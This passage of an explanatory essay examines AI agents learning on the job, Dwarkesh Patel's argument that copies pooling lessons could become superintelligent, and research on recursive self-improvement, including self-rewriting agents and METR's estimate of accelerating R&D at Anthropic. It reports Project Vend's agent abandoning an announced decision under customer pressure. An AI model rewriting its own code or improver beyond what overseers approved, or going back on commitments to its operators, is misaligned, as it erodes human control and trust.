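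Self-grading cannot explain this loss, because Ye and colleagues told the agent whether each attempt had really succeeded. Many of its lessons were plausible but useless, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent could only click and type in a browser. The researchers then gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from the websites and a list of actions the agent could not take. This recovered 31% of the loss, but in both shuffled orders the agent still did better with no memory.

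### Lessons that go out of date

An outdated note is hard to detect because the note itself hasn't changed. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), also by Nakayashiki, calls a memory stale when the current version of its source no longer supports it. The note about cents may still point to the invoice and bank statement that justified it in March. Only a newer invoice or payment would show that the client now uses dollars.

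Searching by similarity does not help either. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that an outdated note can match the current task perfectly. It also stresses that stale memories do more damage when an agent acts than when it answers questions, since an agent can send a payment to the wrong place. It proposes checking the live environment before relying on a note, when the check is worth its cost. If there is a 1% chance that the client has changed its format, and a wrong entry would be off by $1,237.50, the expected error is about $12 per invoice. Looking up a recent payment costs far less. Checking a note about a customer's preferred greeting would probably not be worthwhile.

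The changing database in Continual Learning Bench is an easier test in one respect, because the agent learns that it has changed. The bookkeeping agent would probably get no such warning.

### Checking lessons before storing them

Having a better model review stored lessons worked poorly as a way to catch wrong ones when Asadolahi and colleagues tried it. They had several models re-grade a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled and graded itself. Haiku's grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. A review by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation only to 0.32, and averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models did no better. The reviewers tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

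Outside evidence can help even when it doesn't include the right answer. Asadolahi and colleagues flagged the database agent's queries if they crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that was not in the question. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong. Marking the flagged queries as untrustworthy raised the agent's average accuracy over two runs from 54.0% to 56.9%. The bookkeeping agent could similarly check each entry against a bank payment before storing it as a success.

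Comparing successful attempts with failed ones also helps. In the method of Zhu, Qi and colleagues, two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, and the method stores only those that both original models approve. Human reviewers found that 5% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake, compared with 22% when one model reflected on a single attempt. On customer-service tasks that weren't used to build the memory, success averaged 85.1% with this method, 76.5% with simple reflection and 76.4% with no memory. However, the method requires four attempts at every practice task, and its approval step rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

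### Confidence and deletion

An agent can also record how much evidence supports each memory. A memory that has helped once in one use has a success rate of 100%, and one that has helped 97 times in 100 has a rate of 97%, but the second deserves more trust. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, deal with this by representing a memory's usefulness as a range of possible values that narrows as evidence accumulates. In the simplest version of this idea, the estimated chance that a memory will help is

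(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

which gives 67% for the memory with one success and 96% for the other. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a small trained model makes the estimate for each new task, because a method that works on small problems may fail on large ones.

Xu and colleagues report consistent improvements on reasoning and programming tests. But their system measures how much each memory helped by repeating the task without it and comparing the results. This takes a lot of computation and requires a dependable way to score the work. If an agent counts its failures as successes, it will become more confident in its errors.

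Deletion also depends on good scoring. Xiong and colleagues removed a record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. When the scores came from an answer key, deletion raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the scores came from a language model, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model misjudged some useful records.

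### Repeated errors in a working shop

Project Vend is an example from outside the laboratory. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, with tools for keeping notes. Employees talked it into giving them discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have never stored the lesson, stored it but failed to use it, or remembered its decision and given in to new requests anyway.

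In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop. The agent had also tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery times before looking them up. Anthropic's staff instructed it to check both first, and its quotes became more realistic. This improvement does not show that the agent could learn from the mistake by itself, because people noticed the repeated error and wrote the rule that corrected it.

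## The argument that copies pooling their lessons would become superintelligent

Dwarkesh Patel considers the inability to learn on the job the main weakness of current AI models, and he argues that fixing it could quickly produce a superintelligence. His reason is that a company can run one model as thousands of copies and could, in principle, pass each copy's lessons to all the others. An experienced accountant, by comparison, can teach a colleague only slowly, and much of what the accountant knows is lost at retirement.

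### Patel's version and Sutskever's

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines copies of a model working throughout the economy. He assumes that someone has already found a way for models to learn on the job as people do. Unlike people, they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so that one AI would be learning every job in the world. Patel writes that once that is possible, such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without further algorithmic progress.

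The argument has four premises:

1. One model can learn on the job about as well as a person.
2. Many copies of it work in different jobs.
3. Its developer can combine their lessons in a single system.
4. A system with all those lessons would be superintelligent.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a related account in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He described a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a brilliant student who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor after deployment. Sutskever treats superintelligence as the ability to learn any job, so a system could have it before its first day of work, whereas Patel thinks it comes from the lessons that the copies accumulate.

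In the interview, Patel raised the idea of merging the copies' lessons and asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI ability. Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible but its speed was hard to predict. He also expects different companies' AIs to specialise in different fields, whereas Patel pictures one model that can do everything.

### Learning as well as a person

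No published test shows that a model meets the first premise. The best agent in the original Continual Learning Bench results achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, and nobody has published human scores on the same tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June essay, pointed out that learning a lot from a few examples might require a great deal of computation, in which case the copies would improve more slowly than Patel suggests. Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many, to train one model. A model that needed no more examples or computation than a person to learn the same things could therefore become vastly superhuman on existing hardware. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to doubt that models will match human learning with so little computation.

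### Twenty million hours and far fewer lessons

The second premise is about scale. If 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours a year, together they accumulate 20 million hours of experience a year. A person who works the same hours for 40 years accumulates 80,000, so the copies would gain 250 careers' worth of experience every year.

But many of those hours would teach the same things. Suppose a job has 1,000 possible lessons, and each copy meets 50 of them at random in a year. The chance that one copy misses a particular lesson is 0.95, and the chance that *n* copies all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. The expected number of lessons in the pool is therefore

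1,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

Ten copies would find about 401 lessons, 50 copies 923, and 100 copies 994. The other 9,900 copies could add only about six more. Real copies' lessons might overlap more, because the copies approach problems in the same way. When Patel asked what a company would gain from many copies of Sutskever, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns because "you want people who think differently".

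Patel came to a similar view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects each of the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from deployment and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would notice anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this effect. They divided records of web tasks among 20 simulated users and gave each user's agent lessons from that user's history, with or without lessons from the other users. When an agent had no experience of the website it was using, sharing raised the proportion of steps it got right by 4.1 percentage points. The gain fell to 1.3 points when agents' own histories covered the website for about half of the tasks, and disappeared (−0.1) at 99% coverage.

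The calculation with 1,000 lessons treats all lessons as equally common, so it leaves out a large pool's advantage in finding rare cases. Suppose a kind of fraud turns up once in a million hours of bookkeeping. An accountant has about an 8% chance of seeing it in a career, while 10,000 copies together would see it about 20 times a year. Extra copies are therefore most useful in jobs where rare cases matter.

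### Combining lessons as shared notes

The easiest way to pool lessons is to let all the copies read and write the same notes. People already do something like this by hand. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes ClawHub, a public registry where users publish skills for agents and others install them. *SkillClaw* (2026) automates this with an agent that turns many users' ordinary sessions into shared skills and keeps revising them.

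Agents can learn faster by sharing notes. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their successful attempts and rules reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed about 500 questions. The group took about a tenth of the time but needed about as many questions in total.

Whether sharing also makes agents more capable depends on the method. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, tested agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna on the 301 questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and several steps of reasoning:

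| Lessons available to the agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Its own | 46.8% |
| The shared pool | 50.8% |
| Both | 52.2% |

The agents answered 12 more questions with both sources than with no memory, a modest gain. The five other memory systems in the comparison all did worse than no memory. In a second experiment, average accuracy rose from 40.4% with two agents to 55.0% with eight. But each additional agent also brought 20 more practice questions, so the number of agents may not have caused the increase.

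Patel's argument also works only if lessons from one job can be used in another. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini lessons from other kinds of programming task, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%. Most of what transferred was working habits, such as checking the required output format and writing a quick test. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Raw records of commands helped less than general advice, partly because the agent sometimes copied commands that did not work in the new setting. Good working habits are useful in almost any job, but an agent would have to learn much more than these to know every job.

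Shared notes would also have to be searchable. If each of 1,000 jobs had 1,000 lessons of 50 tokens, the pool would contain 50 million tokens, about 50 times the largest context window of Anthropic's flagship models. A single AI with notes on every job could therefore use only a small selection of them at a time.

### When one model reads another's notes

Patel's argument is about copies of one model, but a pool of lessons kept for years will have to serve later models too. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored 51.5% without lessons, 51.8% with lessons from DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with lessons from Qwen3-Coder, and 54.3% with lessons it had written itself. *EpiCon* (2026) reports better results from a shared memory bank, which raised other models' scores by an average of 3.2 points across eleven benchmarks and other harnesses' scores by 4.2, though not every benchmark improved.

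Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, published in June, try to translate between models. In their tests, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take turns on questions that require several facts, and pass notes to one another. One small language model rewrites each note before storing it, and another rephrases it to suit the model that will read it next. For example, it gave the same facts about two film directors to one model as a table and to another as a chain of evidence. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the models taking part, judged the final answers:

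| Question set | Notes passed on unchanged | Best other method | Rosetta Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.2% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.8% | 49.3% | 59.7% |
| MuSiQue | 21.0% | 24.2% | 37.1% |

These are large improvements, although the last two test sets had fewer than 70 questions each. Rosetta Memory mostly kept its lead when Yang and colleagues tested it with models it had not trained with. The translation can lose information, for instance by cutting a fact that a weaker model needs. The results show that models can make better use of one another's notes, but each note lasted for only one question, so the experiment did not test whether models can learn from each other's professional experience.

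### Training one model on everyone's experience

Skills that nobody can write down would have to reach the other copies through the weights. Patel relays Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model. The developer would then train that model on all their experience in batches. Each batch would mix material from many jobs, which might cause less forgetting than training on one job after another.

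*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a small working version of this pooling, with up to 96 two-armed robots. For each task, the robots shared one model, which was first trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the equipment and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its record from just before the attempt ended, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the model more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. This let one robot learn from another's success at the step where it had failed.

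The hardest task was packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Every robot practised for the same amount of time, so larger fleets also had more experience:

| Robots in the fleet | Success at packing a phone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

The starting model had succeeded in 79.2% of trials, so learning from four or eight robots made it worse, perhaps because so few robots produced too few successes to learn from. Going from 16 to 96 robots cut the number of failures in 120 trials from 16 to 2, which is a big difference for a machine that has to work unattended, even though the success rate rose by less than 12 points, which looks like diminishing returns.

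The search also improved the results. With 16 robots, success fell from 86.7% to 64.2% when the system instead trained on all successful moments equally. A hive mind would need something similar, or rare lessons would have too little effect on its training among millions of routine ones. All the robots practised the same task, so the experiment is good evidence that copies can pool experience within one job, but it did not test whether one model could learn many jobs.

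### Merging separately trained models

A developer could instead let each copy train separately and then combine the weights. The simplest method calculates how far each copy's weights have moved from the original and adds the average change:

merged weights = original weights + (sum of the *k* copies' changes) / *k*

Averaging the copies' weights takes little compute, but it can dilute a lesson that only one copy has learned. In the earlier example of the invoice network with two weights, *w*₂ had to be 2 for the client that lists prices in cents. If one copy has learned this and another, which has never processed that client's invoices, still has *w*₂ = 0, the merged value is 1. The network then moves the decimal point only one place and enters $12,500. If only one copy in 100 has learned the lesson, the merged value is 0.02, and the lesson is practically lost.

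Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged up to nine specialists in fields such as algebra, physics and programming. They tested 10,866 merged models, and included methods that trim or rescale the changes before averaging them. The models' average error in predicting text closely followed

error = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists, *A* sets the size of the gain from merging, and *b* is a small correction. If *b* is zero, merging five specialists closes 80% of the gap between a single specialist and the floor, and nine close 89%. All further specialists together could close only the last 11%. Larger models had a lower floor, so in this formula a bigger model can achieve what more specialists cannot.

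The merged model performed almost as well as one model trained on all nine fields, and took a tiny fraction of the compute to make. But nine specialists are far fewer than 10,000, and a model that predicts text well may not do a job well. Merging looks like a good way to combine a few broad specialists with little compute, but it seems poorly suited to collecting thousands of small lessons.

### Lessons that conflict

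Two correct lessons can contradict each other. One bookkeeping agent might learn that invoices list prices in cents while another learns that they list dollars, and each is right about its own client. The pool therefore has to record where each lesson applies. Hu and colleagues' agents did better when they first searched for lessons from the same website than when they searched all lessons by similarity.

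Preferences are especially easy to misapply. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, some followed the wrong user's, despite clear labels and instructions not to. Their own system shares only the procedure, such as "check which naming convention this user prefers", and keeps the preference in that user's memory.

A lesson may also work well in most places and badly in one. Li and colleagues handle this by combining an agent's own results with everyone else's:

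estimated usefulness = (own successes + κ × others' success rate) / (own uses + κ)

The constant κ sets how much weight other agents' results get. Suppose κ is 2 and a lesson has worked for other agents 90% of the time. A new agent starts with an estimate of 0.9. If the lesson then fails three times in a row for that agent, the estimate falls to 1.8 / 5 = 0.36, and the agent will probably stop using it, though others can continue. When Li and colleagues stopped ranking lessons by results, accuracy on GAIA fell to 48.2%, the same as with no memory.

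Pooling also spreads bad lessons. In one test, Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts. Performance fell by 5.9 points when agents shared lessons and by 1.5 points when they didn't. Part of the difference may be because the agents that didn't share already had less relevant lessons. Still, an error in a shared pool can reach many more agents.

### Local knowledge and private data

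Much of what an employee learns is true only at one firm. Patel emphasises this in his December essay with the example of a biologist judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The right answer depends partly on how the laboratory prepares its slides. Patel uses such examples to show why AI needs to learn on the job, but they also weaken his case for pooling. If 80 of the 100 lessons in a job are specific to the employer, a pool of other firms' experience can supply at most 20. *MemCo* (2026) notes that the value of shared experience can depend on the environment where it is used.

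Pooling within a firm avoids this problem. Patel points out that a new AI worker could read a company's messages and files in minutes and take on the skills of the AI workers already there. That would be a great advantage over human recruits, but it would make the AI better at working for that company, not at every job.

Many customers would also refuse to share their agents' lessons. An accounting firm has to protect its clients' information, and a bank whose agent finds a better way to detect fraud has little reason to give it to competitors. Li and colleagues remove the original task, the final answer and the full record of the work before sharing a lesson, but acknowledge that this doesn't formally guarantee privacy. Hu and colleagues say real deployments should require appropriate consent.

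The pool would lose few common lessons if many customers refused to contribute. If 90% refused, 1,000 of the 10,000 copies would still contribute, and in the earlier example 100 copies were enough to find nearly everything. The loss would be much greater if whole professions refused. If no hospitals took part, the pool would contain almost nothing about hospital work, however many offices contributed.

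### Knowing every job and being the best at one

If a developer overcame all these obstacles and built a system that could do every job as well as a competent employee, the system would know far more than any person. But it might not be the best at anything, and then it would not be a superintelligence. A client facing a difficult trial gains little from a lawyer who is also a competent chemist, unless the case depends on chemistry. Patel himself writes that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work.

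The robot experiment allows a comparison with both average and outstanding people. Six human operators controlled the robots remotely on the same five tasks:

| Task | Fleet-trained model | Average operator | Best operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 99.2% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Folding clothes | 98.3% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Charging a phone | 97.5% | 71.7% | 95% |
| Assembling a stool | 93.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
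| Packing a phone | 98.3% | 75.0% | 95% |

The shared models beat the average operator on every task, but beat the best operator only at charging and packing a phone. Each operator had only 20 attempts, so the differences from the best operators could easily be due to chance. The operators also controlled the robots remotely, which is harder than using their own hands. The results show that pooled practice can produce very reliable work, but give little reason to think that this work exceeds what the most skilled humans can do.

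Breadth could still lead to greater depth in some fields. A system that knew both law and chemistry might see a connection that specialists in either had missed. It would be more likely to do so if the knowledge were in its weights, because a harness that searches for notes on law will probably not retrieve the relevant one on chemistry. Experience of many rare cases would also add depth. Pooling could plausibly take AI past the best humans in either way, but Patel's argument does not show that it would in most jobs.

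### Whether the first company would pull ahead

In the November interview, Patel suggested that the first company with a human-like learner could place a copy in every job and keep all the gains. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but had a strong intuition that events would go differently. He expects competitors to build something similar after a while and then specialise.

By December, Patel too was arguing against a runaway lead. He expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed that models could learn from examples in their context, and developers are still improving that ability years later. Patel thinks the first company to make progress will release an incomplete version, and that rivals will work out the method by using it. He also says that supposed advantages such as data from chat users have so far done little to reduce competition.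 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also imagines a gradual transition, with developers retraining a model on workplace data weekly and eventually daily. Cursor already retrains its programming agent in much this way, though only for one kind of work.

Patel accepts that if a complete solution appeared suddenly, it would be "game set match", a phrase he takes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Even after a gradual start, a company that copies a rival's method does not get the lessons the rival has collected. Sutskever similarly says that a company that has spent heavily on learning one field will be hard to catch there, because others will not want to repeat the work. He offers this as a reason to expect specialisation, but it is also a reason to expect lasting leads within each field.

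The rarer the lessons, the longer such a lead would last. In the example with 1,000 equally common lessons, after one year a rival with 100 copies would be within about six lessons of a leader with 10,000. But those 100 copies would work only 200,000 hours a year, so they would take five years on average to meet the fraud that turns up once in a million hours. By then the leader would have seen it about 100 times.

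## Whether learning agents could speed up their own improvement

Pooling lessons lets a company's agents collect them faster, but it does not make the next lesson easier to learn. Agents would speed up their own improvement if they used what they had learned to find better ways of improving AI systems, and those methods led to further improvements more quickly. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme form of this, in which a machine designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one.

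### Better agents and better improvers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that proposes, tests and adopts changes to a system its improver. In simplified form, one round of improvement is

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

For the bookkeeping agent, the current version includes its notes, the feedback might be a bank statement, and the improver is the procedure that turns an error into a note. The agent could learn the invoice formats of a thousand clients without changing that procedure. It would be a much better bookkeeper, but it would need as many mistakes to learn the thousandth format as it needed to learn the first.

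According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), improvement becomes recursive when a change the system keeps also alters how it produces the next change. Even then, improvement might slow down, for instance because the system has already made the easy improvements.

To test whether a new training procedure is better than the old one, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes using each to train the same starting robot with equal resources. The new procedure is better if it produces a better robot. Higher scores for this month's robot than last month's would not show this, because this month's robot also had a head start.

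In *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, former ByteDance Seed member Qu Ao argues that most current work is continual self-improvement. Qu says recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which requires AI to help design, train and eventually build its successor, is still a long way off.

### A simple model of accelerating growth

A one-line equation shows what is at stake:

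d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the ability of AI systems, *t* is time, and *r* says how strongly the speed of improvement depends on ability. If ability doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^*r*. Starting from *A* = 1, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *r*)*t*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

except when *r* = 1, where it is *A*(*t*) = e^*t*. Three values of *r* give very different futures:

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
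|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When *r* is 0.5, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so growth falls as a share of current ability. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so ability would double infinitely many times before *t* = 2. Real ability can't become infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would have to limit growth before then.

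The exponent *r* combines two opposing effects. More capable AI does more research, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If doubling *A* multiplies research output by 2^*a* and makes each further unit of progress 2^*b* times as hard, then *r* = *a* − *b*. Growth explodes only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1.

Nobody can measure *r* well yet, partly because ability has no natural unit. Suppose one index doubles every year and another rises by one point each time the first doubles. Both describe the same progress, but the first suggests *r* = 1 and the second, which rises in a straight line, suggests *r* = 0. Budgets, staff and computing power have also grown with ability, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a speed-up. Most of the historical record also comes from a time when people did nearly all the research.

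### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real agent, so the best-known attempt to build a self-improving agent, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tests each change instead.

The system began with one programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents mattered, because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

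After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for editing particular lines instead of whole files, and had started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one.

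All of these changes were to the harness. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, kept the same weights, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rules for choosing parents. The best harness also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the best one.

In a control run, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improved agents did not modify themselves. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which is good evidence that improved agents also made better modifications. It does not show that improvement accelerated. The full run took about two weeks and a great deal of computation.

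### Successors that rewrite the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. Getting better at another kind of task, such as writing poetry, would not make an agent better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program, all of which the system can edit.

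Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track their performance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved hyperagents from those two fields to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The improvers still produced better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task-solving part. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a system learned something general about how to improve. However, the underlying model, the tasks and the tests stayed fixed, and the researchers state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

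*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) directly tested whether a revised improver does better over several rounds. The system retains policies for changing its training data, harness and model, and a higher layer can rewrite the improver. After one shared round, the original improver and a rewritten one each continued from the same system with the same budget. In the second round, the original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. By the fifth round, the gains had fallen to 0.7 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues report total gains of 20.7 and 26.2 points over all five rounds, not counting the resources used to rewrite the improver.

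The rewritten improver was better than the original throughout, but both slowed by more than 80%. On this scale, improvement slowed as ability rose, which means *r* is below zero in the growth model. Tests with a maximum score would cause some slowing whatever the improver did, so the result is weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that works on a task closer to what AI laboratories do. An inner agent optimises code for AI research problems, and an outer agent rewrites the inner one to make it a more efficient researcher. In an eight-day run without human help, the outer agent found seven successive improvements, each of which raised results on data the inner agent never saw.

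But the outer agent stayed the same throughout. The researchers later replaced it with one of the improved agents and ran each version three times from the same starting point. The final scores were about 0.780 and 0.782. After eight days of getting better at research, the agent was not measurably better at improving a research agent, though a small gain could easily go undetected with only three runs per version.

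### DeepMind's learned learning algorithm

Self-modifying agents mostly change the software around a model. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team that included David Silver had a machine find the learning rule itself.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns an agent's actions and rewards into changes to its weights. Oh and colleagues replaced much of that rule with a second neural network, which took in an agent's actions and rewards and produced targets for training the agent. Many agents learned games this way at the same time, while an outer training process adjusted the second network so that the agents would earn more reward.

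A learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed leading algorithms designed by people on those games, and it also worked well in games that weren't used to discover it. A rule learned from a larger and more varied set of environments did better still. This is real progress in learning how to learn, and a better learning rule matters more widely than a better file editor.

People still designed the outer training process, which did not change. The new rule trained agents to play games but did not produce a better rule, so the experiment had only one round of improvement at this level and could not show whether later rounds would be faster.

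### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed source of evidence for faster progress at the frontier. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

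METR's estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is uncertain and rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

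METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

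A doubling of speed is not enough to determine *r*, even if AI caused all of it, because *r* also depends on how much ability rose over the same period. If ability doubled, *r* would be 1; if it quadrupled, *r* would be 0.5; and if it rose by only 59%, *r* would be 1.5. The trend in EdgeBench, where newer models learn faster within a task, does not determine *r* either.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

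One way to check METR's attribution is to start from the work that AI does. In a METR (2026) note from July, Thomas Kwa began with an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic produces. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does not speed up the other half. A standard formula from economics then gives

researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level

Other versions of the formula give values between 2.3 and 2.9. But eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful, since AI can write long-winded code or test ideas not worth testing. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

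Research also needs computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same amount of compute, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the progress. That is close to METR's 1.9, but the inputs are rough, so the match could be a coincidence. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy them more compute. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

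METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but Tadepalli's point is about the compute used for experiments. They disagree partly about whether to credit AI or compute. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, those chips are an indirect effect of AI. But chips cost money, and a shortage or regulation could cut off the supply. A self-improvement loop that needed only better software would be much harder to slow.

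### A loop through training runs

This acceleration doesn't depend on a deployed agent remembering its work. At Anthropic, a Claude model writes code for experiments and helps analyse the results. Researchers decide which results to trust and which ideas to put into the next model. The company then trains and tests that model and gives it to the researchers, who can run the next experiments faster. The improvement passes from one generation to the next through new weights, and people make important decisions at every stage. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

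This loop would keep running even if every agent forgot everything at the end of each session, so faster research is not evidence that agents learn on the job. An agent can also learn on the job without speeding up research, as the bookkeeping agent would if it remembered all its clients.

Memory could still help agents speed up their own improvement. A research agent that remembers which experiments failed would waste less compute, and a laboratory could train the next model on records of what its agents did. Qu's experience with CORAL, a system in which several agents do research and share what they find, suggests that such training matters. In an interview with 凤凰网, Qu says that notes and harness changes improved CORAL's results a lot at first, but progress gradually stalled on longer tasks. Training the model on its own experience partly overcame that limit.

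### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most immediate constraint. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the research labour with no extra compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress. Whether that is enough for runaway growth depends on what "progress" means. Suppose labour rises in proportion to *A* and compute stays the same. If progress means units added to *A*, then *r* is 0.55 and growth slows. If it means percentage growth in *A*, then *r* is 1.55, before any deduction for harder problems, and growth explodes. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion depends on this choice and on how fast the problems get harder.

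Slow experiments also limit how fast AI can improve itself. If a research cycle takes three months of training and one month of other work, AI that did the other work instantly would shorten the cycle only from four months to three. A laboratory can partly avoid this delay by testing ideas on small models and combining many of those ideas in one large training run. Drug trials can't be shortened this way, and Silver and Sutton suggest that they may slow AI self-improvement.

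Wen is especially worried about faulty feedback. The September 2026 survey, which found improvements that lasted but none that reliably accelerated, identifies the quality of feedback, changes that interfere with one another and the lack of independent checks as central constraints. Suppose an improver proposes 100 changes, of which 10 would help. A test that passes 80% of the helpful changes and 10% of the others would accept 8 that help and 9 that don't. If some of those 9 damage the improver, the next round starts from a worse position.

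Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the agent with the best score now is not always the one whose descendants do best. Training on correct answers can also make a model worse. Qu found that if a model tries two approaches, rejects them and succeeds with a third, training it only on the third can harm its reasoning.

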